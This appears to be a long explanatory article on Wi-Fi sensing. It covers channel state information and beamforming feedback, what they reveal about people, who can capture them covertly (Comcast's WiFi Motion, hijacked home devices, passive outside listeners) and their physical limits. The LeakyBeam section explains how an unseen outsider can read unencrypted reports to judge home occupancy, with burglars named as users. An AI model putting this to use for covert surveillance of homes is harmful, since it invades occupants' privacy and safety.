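# What Wi-Fi channel measurements reveal about people: covert capture, signal limits, and the distance from activity labels to typed text

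## How Wi-Fi measures the radio path and how a body changes it

Wi-Fi sensing uses ordinary Wi-Fi transmissions to learn about people and objects near the devices that send them. It needs no camera, and the people observed don't have to carry a device. Radio waves from an access point (the radio, usually in a home or office router, that Wi-Fi devices connect to) bounce off walls, furniture and bodies on their way to a phone or laptop, so a person who moves changes how the waves arrive. Researchers have used those changes to detect whether a room is occupied, follow someone across it, tell walking from falling, recognise people by their gait and, in narrow conditions, guess a PIN from finger movements. Attackers can use the same techniques for an inference attack, which means using data collected for one purpose to deduce private information it was not meant to reveal.

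Nobody designed Wi-Fi for any of this. The measurements exist because a receiver cannot decode data without them.

### Why a receiver has to estimate the channel

A Wi-Fi transmitter encodes bits by changing a radio wave's strength and its phase, the point the wave has reached in its repeating cycle. Wi-Fi 7, the current generation, can use 4,096 combinations of strength and phase, so each combination carries twelve bits. This works only when the signal is about ten thousand times as powerful as the noise, according to the tutorial *Wi-Fi* (Geraci, Meneghello and colleagues, 2025). But crossing a room also changes the wave's strength and phase.

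The remedy is to begin every packet with a training field, a pattern that the standard fixes in advance. The receiver compares the pattern that arrived with the pattern that left, and the difference gives an estimate of the channel, meaning everything the radio path did to the signal. In symbols,

$$Y = HX + N$$

where $X$ is the transmitted signal, $Y$ the received one, $N$ the noise and $H$ the channel. During the training field $X$ is known, so the receiver can solve for $H$. For the rest of the packet it uses that $H$ to solve for $X$, which is the data.

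It does this separately for each subcarrier, one of the many narrow frequencies into which a Wi-Fi channel is divided. A 20 MHz channel had 64 subcarriers until Wi-Fi 6, which packs them four times as densely and so fits 256. Each needs its own estimate because each frequency interacts with the room a little differently. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, compare this to how a prism treats different wavelengths of light.

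### Multipath, and what signal strength hides

Subcarriers differ largely because of multipath, in which a signal reaches the receiver by several routes, direct and reflected, and the copies add together. If two equally strong copies arrive and one has travelled half a wavelength farther, its crests meet the other's troughs and the two cancel. If it has travelled a full wavelength farther, they reinforce each other. Since wavelength depends on frequency, the same two routes can cancel on one subcarrier and reinforce on another. When the routes differ by 10 metres, a frequency change of 15 MHz, less than the width of an ordinary channel, is enough to go from cancelling to reinforcing.

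Received signal strength, the figure behind the bars on a phone, throws all this away. It is one number for the total power after the routes have merged. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hands-on Wireless Sensing with Wi-Fi*, write the merged signal as a sum over routes, each with its own amplitude and phase:

$$V = \sum_{n} \|V_n\|\, e^{-j\phi_n}, \qquad \text{strength in dB} = 10\log_{10}\|V\|^2$$

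Processing cannot recover the separate routes from that one number. A slight change in one route can swing the total up or down, and the reading varies even when nothing in the room moves. Signal strength is still good enough to detect a person or estimate a rough position, but it works badly for finer tasks. In its review of earlier systems, *Understanding and Modeling of WiFi Signal Based Human Activity Recognition* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports that one early gesture recogniser based on signal strength was 56% accurate over seven gestures.

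### Channel state information and its compressed form

Channel state information (CSI) is the receiver's full estimate of how the radio path changed the signal's strength and phase, for each frequency (subcarrier) and antenna pair. Each entry is a complex number, which can be pictured as an arrow whose length is the change in strength and whose direction is the change in phase. With $N$ receiving antennas, $M$ transmitting antennas and $K$ subcarriers, the estimate is an $N \times M \times K$ block of entries. With a four-antenna router and a two-antenna phone on a modern 20 MHz channel with 234 data-carrying subcarriers, a single packet yields 1,872 complex numbers, while received signal strength yields one number. Sensing systems work on a long series of these blocks, one per packet.

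Beamforming feedback information (BFI) is a compressed summary of the same thing. An access point with several antennas can adjust what each one sends so that the waves reinforce one another at a chosen device. To aim in this way it needs the channel as measured at the far end, so it sends a test frame, the device estimates the CSI, and the device sends back a summary. For every subcarrier $k$ the device first splits its channel matrix into three factors, a standard operation called singular value decomposition:

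$$H_k = U_k\, \Sigma_k\, V_k^{\dagger}$$

$V_k$ describes the patterns across the access point's antennas that get through to the device, $\Sigma_k$ gives the strength with which each pattern gets through, and $U_k$ describes how each arrives across the device's own antennas. The device keeps only the first few columns of $V_k$, converts them to angles, rounds the angles to a fixed number of bits and transmits them. It sends them unencrypted because the delay from encryption would make the estimate stale on arrival, so a passive observer, someone who only listens to radio traffic, can read them.

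BFI loses some information. If a body weakened every route by the same proportion, signal strength and CSI would both change, but $V_k$ would not. Movement appears in BFI only to the extent that it changes how the antennas' signals relate to one another. It is less clear how much this loss matters. The algebra also cancels any phase error common to all the antennas, and Todt and colleagues suggest that compression may filter out noise as well as detail. *PINsight* (Kortz, Paar and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found sensing with BFI to be about as good as sensing with CSI.

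### The fixed part and the changing part

Most of the energy that reaches a receiver has never touched the person in the room. It is useful, then, to write the channel as a part that stays put and a part that moves with the body. In the form that Li and Wang (2026), in *Uni-Fi*, use, slightly simplified,

$$H(f,t) = H_s(f) + A\,e^{-j2\pi d(t)/\lambda}$$

The first term, $H_s(f)$, is the fixed part of the signal at frequency $f$, which combines the direct route with every reflection off walls, floor and furniture. The second term is the changing part, the reflection off the body. $A$ is how much of the signal arrives by that reflected route, $d(t)$ is the length of the route from transmitter to body to receiver at time $t$, and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The exponential can be pictured as an arrow that makes one full turn whenever $d$ changes by one wavelength.

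So the measured CSI is the sum of a long, still arrow and a short, turning one. The sum is longest when the two arrows point the same way and shortest half a turn later. A moving person therefore makes the channel's strength rise and fall, more quickly the faster the person moves.

Wang, Liu and colleagues built their 2015 activity recogniser, CARM, on this relation. Their main practical problem was that the two devices' clocks disagree. At the fastest packet rate they considered, this could rotate the measured phase by as much as 25 full turns between consecutive measurements, while a moving body usually rotates it by much less than a quarter turn. They therefore worked with signal power, which the clock-induced rotation does not change.

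A body reflects the signal from many points. Yang and colleagues treat everything in the room as a scatterer, with walls and furniture contributing to the fixed part of the sum and arms and legs to the changing part. When a person walks, the legs swing faster than the torso moves, so the received signal contains several ripples added together, each with its own frequency. A recogniser can use these frequencies to identify activities. In the CARM model, for example, a fall is a sudden rise in body speed within less than a second.

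### An example with numbers

Li and Wang give the rate of the ripple as the speed at which the route changes length, divided by the wavelength. At 5.2 GHz the wavelength is about 5.8 cm. If a walker changes the length of the reflected route by 2 metres per second, the signal goes through

$$\frac{2\ \text{m/s}}{0.058\ \text{m}} \approx 35\ \text{cycles per second}$$

The 2 metres per second is the rate at which the route's length changes, which can differ from the person's walking speed. Someone walking straight towards two devices that stand side by side shortens the outward and return legs together, so walking at 1 metre per second shortens the route by 2 metres per second. Someone walking along an ellipse with the two devices at its focal points keeps the route's length constant and, in this simple model, produces no ripple.

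A finger that moves 1 cm changes the length of the route by at most about 2 cm, which is a third of a cycle. The short arrow therefore swings through part of a circle and stops.

Breathing is as small a movement as a keystroke, but it repeats. The chest moves 5 to 12 mm. In *FarSense* (2019), a system for measuring respiration, this changed the route's length by less than one wavelength (5.7 cm at its frequency of 5.24 GHz), so the arrow traced only an arc. A breathing rate depends only on the time between swings, so the direction in which the arrow turns doesn't matter. A keystroke happens once, and identifying the key requires the exact shape of one small arc. Yue, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning-Enhanced Human Sensing with Channel State Information* that small movements are also the easiest for background noise to cover.

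### How a model learns to read the ripples

The equation above describes how a body affects the signal, but sensing requires inferring the body's movement from the signal. Physics alone can't determine that movement, since quite different movements can produce nearly the same signal. Most systems learn to make the inference from examples.

Volunteers walk, sit, fall or type while the devices record, and the researchers attach the right label to each stretch of recording. This gives $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of signal and label. A model $f$, nowadays usually a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, takes in a recording and puts out a score for each possible label. Training adjusts those numbers, over and over, to bring down the average error

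$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model favours the wrong label. The researchers then run the model on recordings they held back and report the share it gets right.

This procedure doesn't ensure that the model relies on the movement. If all the falls were recorded on an afternoon when a door was open, the model could lower its error just as well by detecting the open door.

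The usual design is closed-set classification, in which the model chooses one answer from a fixed list it saw in training. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *WiOpen*, point out that a gesture outside the list still gets one of the known names. A model trained on "walking", "sitting" and "falling" will label a rolling suitcase as one of the three. Longer lists only partly solve this. For activity recognition in general, McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hi-OSCAR*, call the gap between what people do in life and what a labelled dataset can hold "insurmountable".

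A model can be trained to recognize activities outside its training list. In *Zero-Fi* (2026), Shen, Guo and colleagues trained a model to match Wi-Fi recordings to written descriptions of how each limb moves. "Answering the phone" and "combing hair", for example, both involve raising an arm to the head, and a model that has learned this movement can use it to recognize an activity it wasn't trained on. Average accuracy on such activities was 69.58%. The model's output is still the name of an activity, though, and somebody has to have written a description of that activity for the model to match.

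### Domains and domain shift

A domain is the set of physical conditions under which data are recorded, such as the room, device position, device model and person. Domain shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. It matters so much in this field because all of these conditions affect the CSI, and their effects are mixed with those of the movement. CARM's average accuracy was above 96% in its ordinary tests and somewhat above 80% for a person and a room not in its training data.

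*A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 200 papers, traces the problem to differences in devices, bodies and surroundings. Two people who do the same thing in the same spot can produce quite different signals, and even their clothing affects the result. Receivers also differ. Li and Wang put three in one place, kept the transmitter unchanged, and found that the raw CSI from the three was on average only 43.7% similar. When they instead compared how fast the path length was changing, similarity rose to 78.1%.

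Kortz and colleagues offer the clearest account of why some shifts hurt more than others. For someone typing on a phone they divide the channel in three:

$$H(t) = H_d(t) + H_e(t) + H_h(t)$$

These are the direct routes, the routes that touch the surroundings but not the hand, and the routes that touch the hand. Only the last group carries any trace of typing. Moving a sofa changes $H_e$ but not $H_h$, so each key still produces the same response against a different background, and a model can learn to subtract backgrounds. Each hand route is the product of the leg from phone to hand, the scattering at the hand, and the leg from hand to router. Moving the phone relative to the router alters both legs, so the same keystroke produces a different pattern in the signal, which the paper calls an encoding change.

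More varied training data does help. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters*, pooled 14 datasets with 1.3 million samples and found that accuracy in unfamiliar domains rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Each doubling of the data therefore improves accuracy by about the same amount, but requires twice as many new samples as the doubling before. Larger models added little.

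### The ladder of inferences

Yue and colleagues sort sensing tasks by how detailed the result is, from detecting a person, to locating one, to recognising an action. The inferences that worry people most are even more detailed.

| Inference | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is anyone there? | Yes or no |
| Location | Where are they? | A zone or a pair of coordinates |
| Activity | What are they doing? | A list of activities |
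| Identity | Which person is it? | A list of people recorded earlier |
| Short input from a known keypad | Which digits did they press? | Ten keys, a few times over |
| Free text | What did they write? | Any string of any length |
| Intent | What do they mean to do? | No agreed list |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. For example, telling six known people apart in one corridor may well be easier than recognising a fall in a stranger's kitchen.

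The difference between keypad entry and free text is larger. Up to and including the keypad, the output is a label or a short string of labels. A six-digit PIN may never have occurred in training, but it is one of a million possibilities, and each digit is one of ten keys whose positions are known. Reconstruction means recovering content that was not on a list beforehand, such as a sentence or an image. A message of only 40 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, is one of about $10^{57}$ strings. The rules of language exclude nearly all of them, but far too many remain to record and label, and the length of the message is also unknown. High accuracy on the simpler tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can reconstruct text, since a model that always separates "typing" from "walking" is only choosing between labels that a researcher supplied.

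Intent is even harder to infer from the channel, which depends on where bodies and objects are and what they are made of. If two people make identical movements in the same room for different reasons, $H$ is identical too, so any guess about their reasons must rely on information other than the radio signal.

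## Who can collect the measurements without being noticed

Observers differ a good deal in how they can get the channel measurements that all of these inferences require. An internet provider already runs the home's router. Someone who has taken over a smart television has a radio inside the home, while a person in a parked car can receive only the signals that pass through the walls.

*SoK*, a 2024 review of 169 papers on wireless sensing by Sun, Chen and Gong, distinguishes attackers who only listen from attackers who also transmit. A listener depends on existing signals, so they can learn nothing from a house without wireless traffic. An attacker who transmits doesn't need that traffic, but other people could detect the transmissions. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed therefore has good reason to rely on the household's own traffic.

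| Observer | Access needed | What they can measure | What people could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network owner or internet provider | Control of the access point's software | The channel to every connected device | A setting in an app, if they hold the account |
| Whoever controls a connected device | Control of the device and, for CSI, a chip that releases it | CSI between the access point and that device; BFI from devices in range | Very little, apart from unexplained outgoing traffic |
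| Passive observer outside | A radio within range | BFI from every device that reports; CSI only for the path to the observer | Nothing on the network, though perhaps the observer |

### The company that runs the router

The operator of the access point is best placed to collect the measurements unnoticed. The access point receives packets from every device and has to estimate the channel for each, and the devices already send it their BFI. Its software only has to keep numbers it would otherwise discard. *Collecting Channel State Information in Wi-Fi Access Points for IoT Forensics* (2023) treats access points as a source of evidence for investigators for much the same reason.

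WiFi Motion, a feature from the large American internet provider Comcast, monitors the signal between a customer's router and other devices in the home and alerts the customer's phone when something disturbs the signal. Stan (2026), in *Comcast turns millions of routers into motion detectors*, dates the start of the rollout to 18 August 2026. Comcast (2026) announced the feature as part of a package for "tens of millions of homes and devices", a figure that refers to the whole package. WiFi Motion stays off until a customer turns it on, and the announcement does not include the number of customers who have done so.

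The capability existed before the launch. Circuit Magazine cites a patent application that Comcast filed in September 2023 and a customer who reported in 2024 that the feature had detected a cat crossing the living room.

The records are coarse. In the version Comcast described before the launch, a customer chose up to three stationary devices, and an alert named the device near the movement but gave no exact position. The app kept seven days of events. At its highest sensitivity, the feature could detect a hand wave. A filter for small pets stopped the alerts they caused, but their movements still appeared in the live view. Even without exact positions, a week of times and device names would show when a household gets up, goes out and comes home.

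Comcast's terms for WiFi Motion matter more here than its resolution. Comcast says it does not monitor the motion or the notifications, but it reserves the right to disclose information from WiFi Motion "without further notice to you" in connection with any law enforcement investigation, any dispute to which Comcast is a party, or a court order or subpoena. Because the clause lists court orders separately, it seems to allow disclosure to investigators who do not have one, subject to whatever the law requires. The dispute could also be between Comcast and the customer. Schneier (2026) quoted the same wording in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* two weeks after the launch.

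A company can promise not to monitor the data and still store it. TidBITS's *Comcast Turns Wi-Fi Gateways into Motion Detectors* reports that Comcast keeps motion events in its cloud systems, where police and courts can request them. According to Circuit Magazine, the documentation doesn't specify what the company retains or for how long.

A partner, lodger or guest may not know that the customer has switched the feature on, because the router looks the same as before. Comcast's terms make the account holder responsible for complying with any law that protects these people. Neighbours may be affected too. Comcast suggested medium sensitivity for homes that share one wall and low sensitivity for those that share several, which makes sense only if the higher settings can respond to people next door.

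Comcast says that WiFi Motion doesn't identify anyone. TidBITS calls this a choice, not a limit of the technology, and points to German research that recognised people from Wi-Fi signals. That is fair, but recognising people would require training on recordings of each person, which motion alerts don't supply. More immediately, Comcast can change the software, and a customer can't tell by looking at a router which measurements it keeps. In its announcement, Comcast promises "additional capabilities" for the wider package in 2027, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the package as part of the company's effort to diversify as it loses cable subscribers.

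### A device inside the home

An attacker who controls a television, speaker or appliance can also collect measurements from inside the house, a case Todt and colleagues include in their threat model. Many connected appliances are insecure and poorly maintained, so an attacker may be able to take over a device that somebody else bought and installed. The appliance would keep working normally. Listening adds no traffic to the network, but the attacker has to send the results somewhere, and a careful owner might notice that.

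Whether an attacker can collect CSI depends on the receiver's chip. A receiver computes CSI inside its radio hardware and then discards it without passing it to ordinary programs on the device. Extracting it requires modified firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), which exists for only a few models. *Lend Me Your Beam* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) puts the number at three chipset families, and *FreeBFI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also says that very few commercial devices allow extraction. Most of the CSI identification studies surveyed by Todt and colleagues used a network card released in 2008, and researchers were still publishing results from it in 2023.

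This scarcity is an obstacle for someone who has taken over a device and must use its chip, but much less of one for someone who brings their own equipment. Sun and colleagues call Wi-Fi attacks easy to conduct because free software for extracting CSI exists, and Xiao and colleagues recorded CSI and BFI with the same laptop. The bigger problem for an observer outside the house is that the CSI they collect describes the path to their own receiver rather than the path between devices inside.

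### Why one listener gets every device's view

CSI describes the channel between a transmitter and a receiver. An observer in the street who estimates CSI from the router's packets measures the path from the router to the street, including the wall and anyone walking past on the pavement. A second view of the house would require a second receiver somewhere else.

BFI describes the channel between the access point and the device that reports it. If a laptop, a phone and a television all send reports, one listener within range can collect measurements of three indoor channels. The listener's position doesn't affect what the reports contain.

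In their walking study, Todt and colleagues collected both CSI and BFI from four positions. They had to record CSI at each position, but one extra receiver that had not joined the network collected the BFI reports from all four. That receiver could have stood anywhere within range.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether reports from several Wi-Fi devices could be used to track a person in a two-storey building with five rooms and one device in each. A single listener two metres outside followed one person from room to room for ten minutes by finding which device's reports were most disturbed. They present this as a feasibility study, and the method depends on knowing which room each device is in.

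### How common the two measurements are

Todt and colleagues report that less than 6% of deployed Wi-Fi devices expose CSI and over half expose BFI. Xiao and colleagues give about 6% for CSI and over 73% for BFI. The two sets of figures appear to come from independent surveys.

Both papers cite the same study for the 6% figure, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. That study, *Enabling Ubiquitous WiFi Sensing with Beamforming Reports* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), measured the availability of CSI across a city.

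The BFI figures are compatible, since 73% is also over half, but they may describe different groups. Todt and colleagues refer to all deployed devices, while Xiao and colleagues refer to devices that comply with Wi-Fi 5 or later. If the 73% is a share of only those newer devices, it leaves out the older ones that lower the overall figure. Todt and colleagues expected the share to rise as people replaced old equipment, so a measurement from 2023 or earlier is probably too low for homes in late 2026.

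A device that supports BFI doesn't necessarily supply everything a sensing system could use. BeamSense, built by Wu and colleagues, combines reports from both ends of a link to recover a fuller description of the channel. Access points routinely ask devices for feedback, but devices seldom ask access points. Xiao and colleagues write that the reverse reports are available from only 1% of devices. To reproduce BeamSense, they had to modify a laptop's network card, which a device's owner can arrange but a stranger outside can't.

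### LeakyBeam: is anyone at home?

Xiao and colleagues built LeakyBeam, an attack that detects only whether anyone is home. The attacker observes passively from outside, without knowing the network password, the floor plan or where the devices are. The paper's examples of such an attacker are a neighbour, a burglar checking a house and a spy with a drone.

LeakyBeam looks for two kinds of change in the reports instead of using a model trained on the home, because the attacker can't record examples inside it beforehand. A person moving around makes successive reports differ more than usual, and the breathing of a person sitting still produces a slow, regular ripple. The clock errors described earlier would hide that ripple, but they affect all of the access point's antennas alike, so comparing one antenna with another cancels them. LeakyBeam classifies the home as occupied if either sign is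 present.

The study tested eight access point models from six brands in three environments, with the reporting device in three different places in each, for a total of nine settings. Eight volunteers acted as the occupants. Across all experiments, the researchers collected about 1.6 million BFI packets in more than 49 hours. The main test used 54 half-minute samples for every combination of access point and setting, divided equally among an empty home, a moving person and a still person.

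LeakyBeam correctly identified 82.7% of the occupied samples (the true positive rate) and 96.7% of the empty ones (the true negative rate). People who kept still were the main difficulty. With the movement test alone, the true positive rate was 57.9% and the true negative rate was 99.7%. Adding the breathing test caught many more occupants but produced a few more false alarms. Results also varied with the equipment, and the best access point had a true positive rate of 93.8% and a true negative rate of 97.6%.

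For a burglar the costly mistake is to take an occupied house for an empty one, which happened in 17.3% of the occupied samples. How often an "empty" verdict would be wrong also depends on how often people are at home. If a house is occupied half the time, the share of "empty" verdicts that come from an occupied house is

$$\frac{0.173}{0.173 + 0.967} \approx 15\%$$

In a house that is occupied 70% of the time, the same error rates make an "empty" verdict wrong about 29% of the time. An "occupied" verdict is more reliable, at about 96% correct in a house that is occupied half the time.

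### Why the wall matters so little

The paper's abstract gives 20 metres as the distance for the 82.7% and 96.7% results, but its floor plans appear to show the listener about 2 metres outside the home in those tests. The evidence for 20 metres comes from a separate experiment with one access point, where the researchers moved the listener from 0 to 25 metres away. At 20 metres, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) was still about 88.3%.

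A laptop in the living room measures its channel and turns the result into numbers before transmitting them, so the wall weakens only the radio wave that carries them. A listener outside may miss some packets, but any packet it can decode contains the same numbers that the laptop wrote.

Distance reduces the number of reports that arrive but does not change their contents. Devices usually send these BFI reports in a slow, heavily error-corrected form, which carries farther than ordinary data. At 20 metres, through a concrete wall, the listener still received about seven reports a second, 76% of those sent. By 25 metres the listener was failing to capture the packets, and accuracy dropped sharply.

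The researchers also tested an earlier attack that estimates CSI from outside. Its balanced accuracy was 68.3% right next to the home and 50.6%, about chance, at 5 metres. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older attack, which detects only movement and so misses anyone sitting still. LeakyBeam's own movement test, used alone, averages only 78.8% on the figures above. But detecting only movement is the same handicap at every distance, so it can't explain why the CSI attack's accuracy fell so much within 5 metres.

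The two methods differ more clearly in a test with distractions. While the home was empty, the researchers had people walk near the listening device, then moved the device itself, as would happen if an attacker held it.

| Conditions outside an empty home | CSI: correctly reported empty | BFI: correctly reported empty |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| People moving near the listener | 50.2% | 93.3% |
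| Listener itself moving | 17.9% | 96.7% |

The CSI method misclassified movement in the street as movement in the house. Movement in the street didn't show up in the BFI reports, because the indoor device had measured a path that didn't pass through the street.

### The limit set indoors

Because the measurements are sent digitally, a listener outside can receive an exact copy, but it contains only the detail that the indoor device measured and kept after compression. The listener may get less if packets go missing. If a sleeping person barely affects the path between the router and the television, even a perfect copy of the television's report won't reveal that person.

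When the researchers varied the occupant's distance from the reporting device, they could detect walking up to about 7 metres from it. Sitting was the hardest behaviour to detect, but they still detected it 86.7% of the time at 4 metres. An occupant's distance from their own laptop can therefore matter more than the attacker's distance from the house. Accuracy also varied by device. It averaged 91.4% over ten laptops, phones, tablets and household gadgets, but was only 80.8% for a smart speaker with a single antenna, a narrow channel and little traffic.

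Reports are also infrequent. The access points in the main test produced between 9 and 17 a second. Tracing a ripple takes at least two measurements per cycle, so ten reports a second can trace ripples of up to five cycles a second. That covers breathing, but the walker in the earlier example produced about 35 cycles a second. For movement that fast, ten reports a second can show that the channel is changing, which is enough to detect a person, but they can't trace the ripple itself. Todt and colleagues still recognised walkers from about ten reports a second, so some information about faster movement survives, but an attack that depends on the exact shape of a brief movement has much less information to use.

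### When there is little to overhear

A passive observer can't make a home produce BFI. An access point has to request it, and at least one device has to support it. How often BFI is reported depends on the access point model and on what people are doing online. When Xiao and colleagues ran six kinds of application on all eight access points, cloud services produced the most reports, an average of 13.4 a second, and music streaming produced the fewest, 8.1.

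In the researchers' tests, accuracy stayed over 92.2% when an access point produced more than five reports a second, and fell at lower rates. Seven of the eight access points stayed above five with every application, while the eighth dropped to 1.3 when traffic was light or moderate. An idle network gave limited protection, because seven of the eight still produced more than 4.1 reports a second, a rate at which the researchers put accuracy at 88.2%. A moving person raised the rate by an average of 2.25 reports a second.

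Todt and colleagues generated steady, heavy traffic for each of their four positions, tuned to produce as many reports as possible, and obtained about ten a second. Household traffic is intermittent, so laboratory results based on constant traffic may overstate how much an observer would collect from a particular person on a particular evening.

LeakyBeam also assumes that the access point has more than one antenna, as any access point that uses beamforming does, and that the reporting device stays still. A moving phone hardly matters for occupancy detection, since somebody is usually carrying it, but a robot vacuum cleaner can make an empty house look occupied.

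The occupants have little to notice because the observer sends nothing, so the router has no unfamiliar device to list and no extra traffic to log. Someone might spot a stranger with a laptop 20 metres away, but a neighbour could listen from home.

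## What the signal can resolve, and what walls and distance take away

Wi-Fi can detect the rise and fall of a chest from 20 metres away but still fail to distinguish two people standing a metre apart. Detecting one small movement depends mainly on the signal's wavelength, which is a few centimetres. Separating two things that move at once depends on the width of the channel and the number of antennas, and Wi-Fi's resolution is much coarser for this task. Good results in detecting breathing are therefore poor evidence that the same equipment could follow two people around a room.

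### One movement or two

Wi-Fi can detect very small movements because they change the phase of the reflected signal. Kong and Chen (2025) used a frequency of 5.25 GHz in *CIRSense* to measure breathing and distance. At that frequency, a chest that moves 5 mm towards a transmitter and receiver placed side by side shortens the signal's path by 1 cm and shifts its phase by about 63 degrees. A narrow channel is enough to detect this shift, because the receiver only has to compare the reflection with the same reflection a moment earlier.

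Two simultaneous reflections are harder because the receiver gets only their sum. It can try to split them by delay. A route with delay $\tau$ turns the phase by $2\pi f\tau$ at frequency $f$, so two routes whose delays differ by $\Delta\tau$ drift apart in phase by $2\pi B\,\Delta\tau$ between one edge of a channel of width $B$ and the other. If that drift is a small part of a turn, the two look like one route. The usual criterion asks for a full turn, which gives

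$$\Delta\tau \ge \frac{1}{B}, \qquad \Delta L = c\,\Delta\tau \ge \frac{c}{B}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $\Delta L$ the difference in route length. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Path to Diversity*, a tutorial on the physics of Wi-Fi sensing, reach the same limit by another argument. On a graph of strength against delay, each route appears as a hump whose width depends on $1/B$, and humps that are too close merge.

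Some sources give $c/(2B)$ instead of $c/B$ because they measure the distance to the person, not the whole route out to the person and back. If the transmitter and receiver stand side by side, a person one metre farther away adds two metres to the route, so the smallest resolvable difference in distance is half the smallest resolvable difference in the route. *Toward Integrated Sensing and Communications in IEEE 802.11bf Wi-Fi Networks* (2022) uses the whole route and gives about 2 metres for a 160 MHz channel. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enhanced Real-Time Wi-Fi Sensing Through Single Transceiver Pair*, work out the distance from person to receiver when the devices stand apart. They find that $c/(2B)$, or 3.75 metres at 40 MHz, is the best case and that resolution is worse at most positions.

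| Channel width | Smallest delay difference | Route length, $c/B$ | Distance at best, $c/(2B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MHz | 50 ns | 15 m | 7.5 m |
| 80 MHz | 12.5 ns | 3.75 m | 1.9 m |
| 160 MHz | 6.25 ns | 1.9 m | 0.94 m |
| 320 MHz | 3.1 ns | 0.94 m | 0.47 m |

In an example from *Path to Diversity*, two people 1.2 metres apart merge into one blob at 20 MHz and separate at 320 MHz, the widest channel in Wi-Fi 7. At 0.8 metres apart they merge even at 320 MHz, although the last column of the table might suggest otherwise. Separating people by delay depends on the difference in length between the signal's routes via each person, which is not the same as the distance between them. Two people on opposite sides of a room can have routes of equal length, and then no amount of bandwidth separates them by delay.

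A receiver can locate one person much more precisely than it can separate two, because it can find the middle of a broad hump in the signal if there is only one. Using a 160 MHz channel, which can't separate routes whose lengths differ by less than 1.9 metres, Kong and Chen measured a person's distance with an average error of 0.09 metres. They knew how far apart the devices were, and the person stood still and breathed normally. For two people well apart, the average errors were about 0.10 and 0.14 metres. These rose to about 0.24 and 0.28 metres when the two moved close together, because both then affected the same or neighbouring delays.

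Researchers can widen the effective channel by combining many frequencies. *Path to Diversity* describes UWB-Fi, a system that hopped among 20 channels spread over 4.7 GHz within 20 milliseconds and separated three people standing within 0.4 metres. Household devices don't normally hop like this, so a passive observer is limited to the resolution of the channel the household uses.

A receiver can also separate people by speed, because people moving at different speeds produce ripples of different frequencies. Distinguishing two frequencies requires a measurement lasting roughly one divided by the difference between them. Two people who take 12 and 15 breaths a minute differ by 0.05 cycles a second, so separating them takes about 20 seconds, and the measurement still wouldn't show which of them was sitting where.

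### Direction, and what a model already knows

A receiver with several antennas can estimate the direction of a reflection from the small differences in phase between them. Liu and colleagues give the smallest angle it can resolve as

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N\,d\,|\cos\theta|}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $N$ the number of receiving antennas, $d$ the gap between neighbouring antennas and $\theta$ the direction of the person, measured from straight ahead. With three antennas half a wavelength apart, this comes to 0.667 radians, or 38 degrees. At a distance of 4 metres, a 38-degree wedge is 2.8 metres wide. A fourth antenna narrows it to about 2 metres, while a person 60 degrees off to one side doubles the angle.

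Algorithms can beat this limit when the signal is strong, but *Path to Diversity* warns that one of the best known, MUSIC, does much worse when the arriving signals are copies of one another, as reflections of a single transmission are. Adding devices is more dependable, because each pair of devices measures the room from a different angle. Geraci and colleagues put the resolution at about a metre for the ordinary 2.4 and 5 GHz bands, and at centimetres for much higher frequencies, where channels are far wider.

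Yet published results often seem to beat these limits. Liu and colleagues located a person with an average error of 0.61 metres from a single transmitter and receiver. Part of the explanation is that locating one person is easier than separating two. They also point to information from outside the current measurement: what the model learned in training about bodies, and what it inferred a moment ago about where the person was. They prove that such side information lowers the floor on the mean squared error by a factor of

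$$e^{-2I/p}$$

where $p$ is the number of quantities the model estimates and $I$ is how much the side information adds to what the measurement already reveals. For a position with two coordinates, one unit of $I$ (about 1.4 bits) lowers the floor to 37% of its former value. A precise answer may therefore owe a good deal to the model's expectations, which help only while the person behaves as expected.

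### Movements that barely change the signal

How visible a movement is depends on its direction and starting point as well as its size. Let $r_T$ be the distance from transmitter to person, $r_R$ the distance from person to receiver and $r_D$ the direct distance between the two devices. The reflected route is then $r_T + r_R$, and the points where it exceeds the direct route by a whole number $n$ of half wavelengths,

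$$r_T + r_R = r_D + n\,\frac{\lambda}{2},$$

form a nested set of ellipsoids with the devices at their focal points. Engineers call the spaces between them Fresnel zones. Each boundary a person crosses turns the reflection by half a cycle, enough to take the total signal from a peak to a trough.

The zones are wide near the direct line and thinner farther out. With devices 4 metres apart at 5.25 GHz, the innermost zone extends 24 cm from the line at its midpoint. A person who walks from the midpoint to 1 metre away from the line crosses 16 boundaries, the last of which are only about 3 cm apart. The signal therefore ripples faster and faster as someone walks away from the line at a steady pace, but it doesn't ripple if they walk along a boundary, the elliptical path described earlier.

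A person inside the innermost zone blocks the direct signal, so its strength falls sharply. Naotunna, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Through-Wall Detection using Software-Defined Radio based on adaptive Principal Component Analysis*, look for this drop because the strong direct signal masks the ripple from the reflection when the person is close to the direct line.

Small movements have another kind of blind spot. The measured power is

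$$|H|^2 = |H_s|^2 + A^2 + 2|H_s|A\cos\varphi$$

where $H_s$ is the fixed part of the channel, $A$ the strength of the body's reflection and $\varphi$ the angle between the two. A cosine is steep halfway between its peak and its trough and flat at either end. Take the chest that swings $\varphi$ by 63 degrees. If the swing is centred on the steep part, $\cos\varphi$ changes by 1.05. If it is centred on a peak, $\cos\varphi$ changes by 0.15, a seventh as much, and the signal dips twice in each breath. With the devices side by side, the person could get from one case to the other by leaning 7 mm forward.

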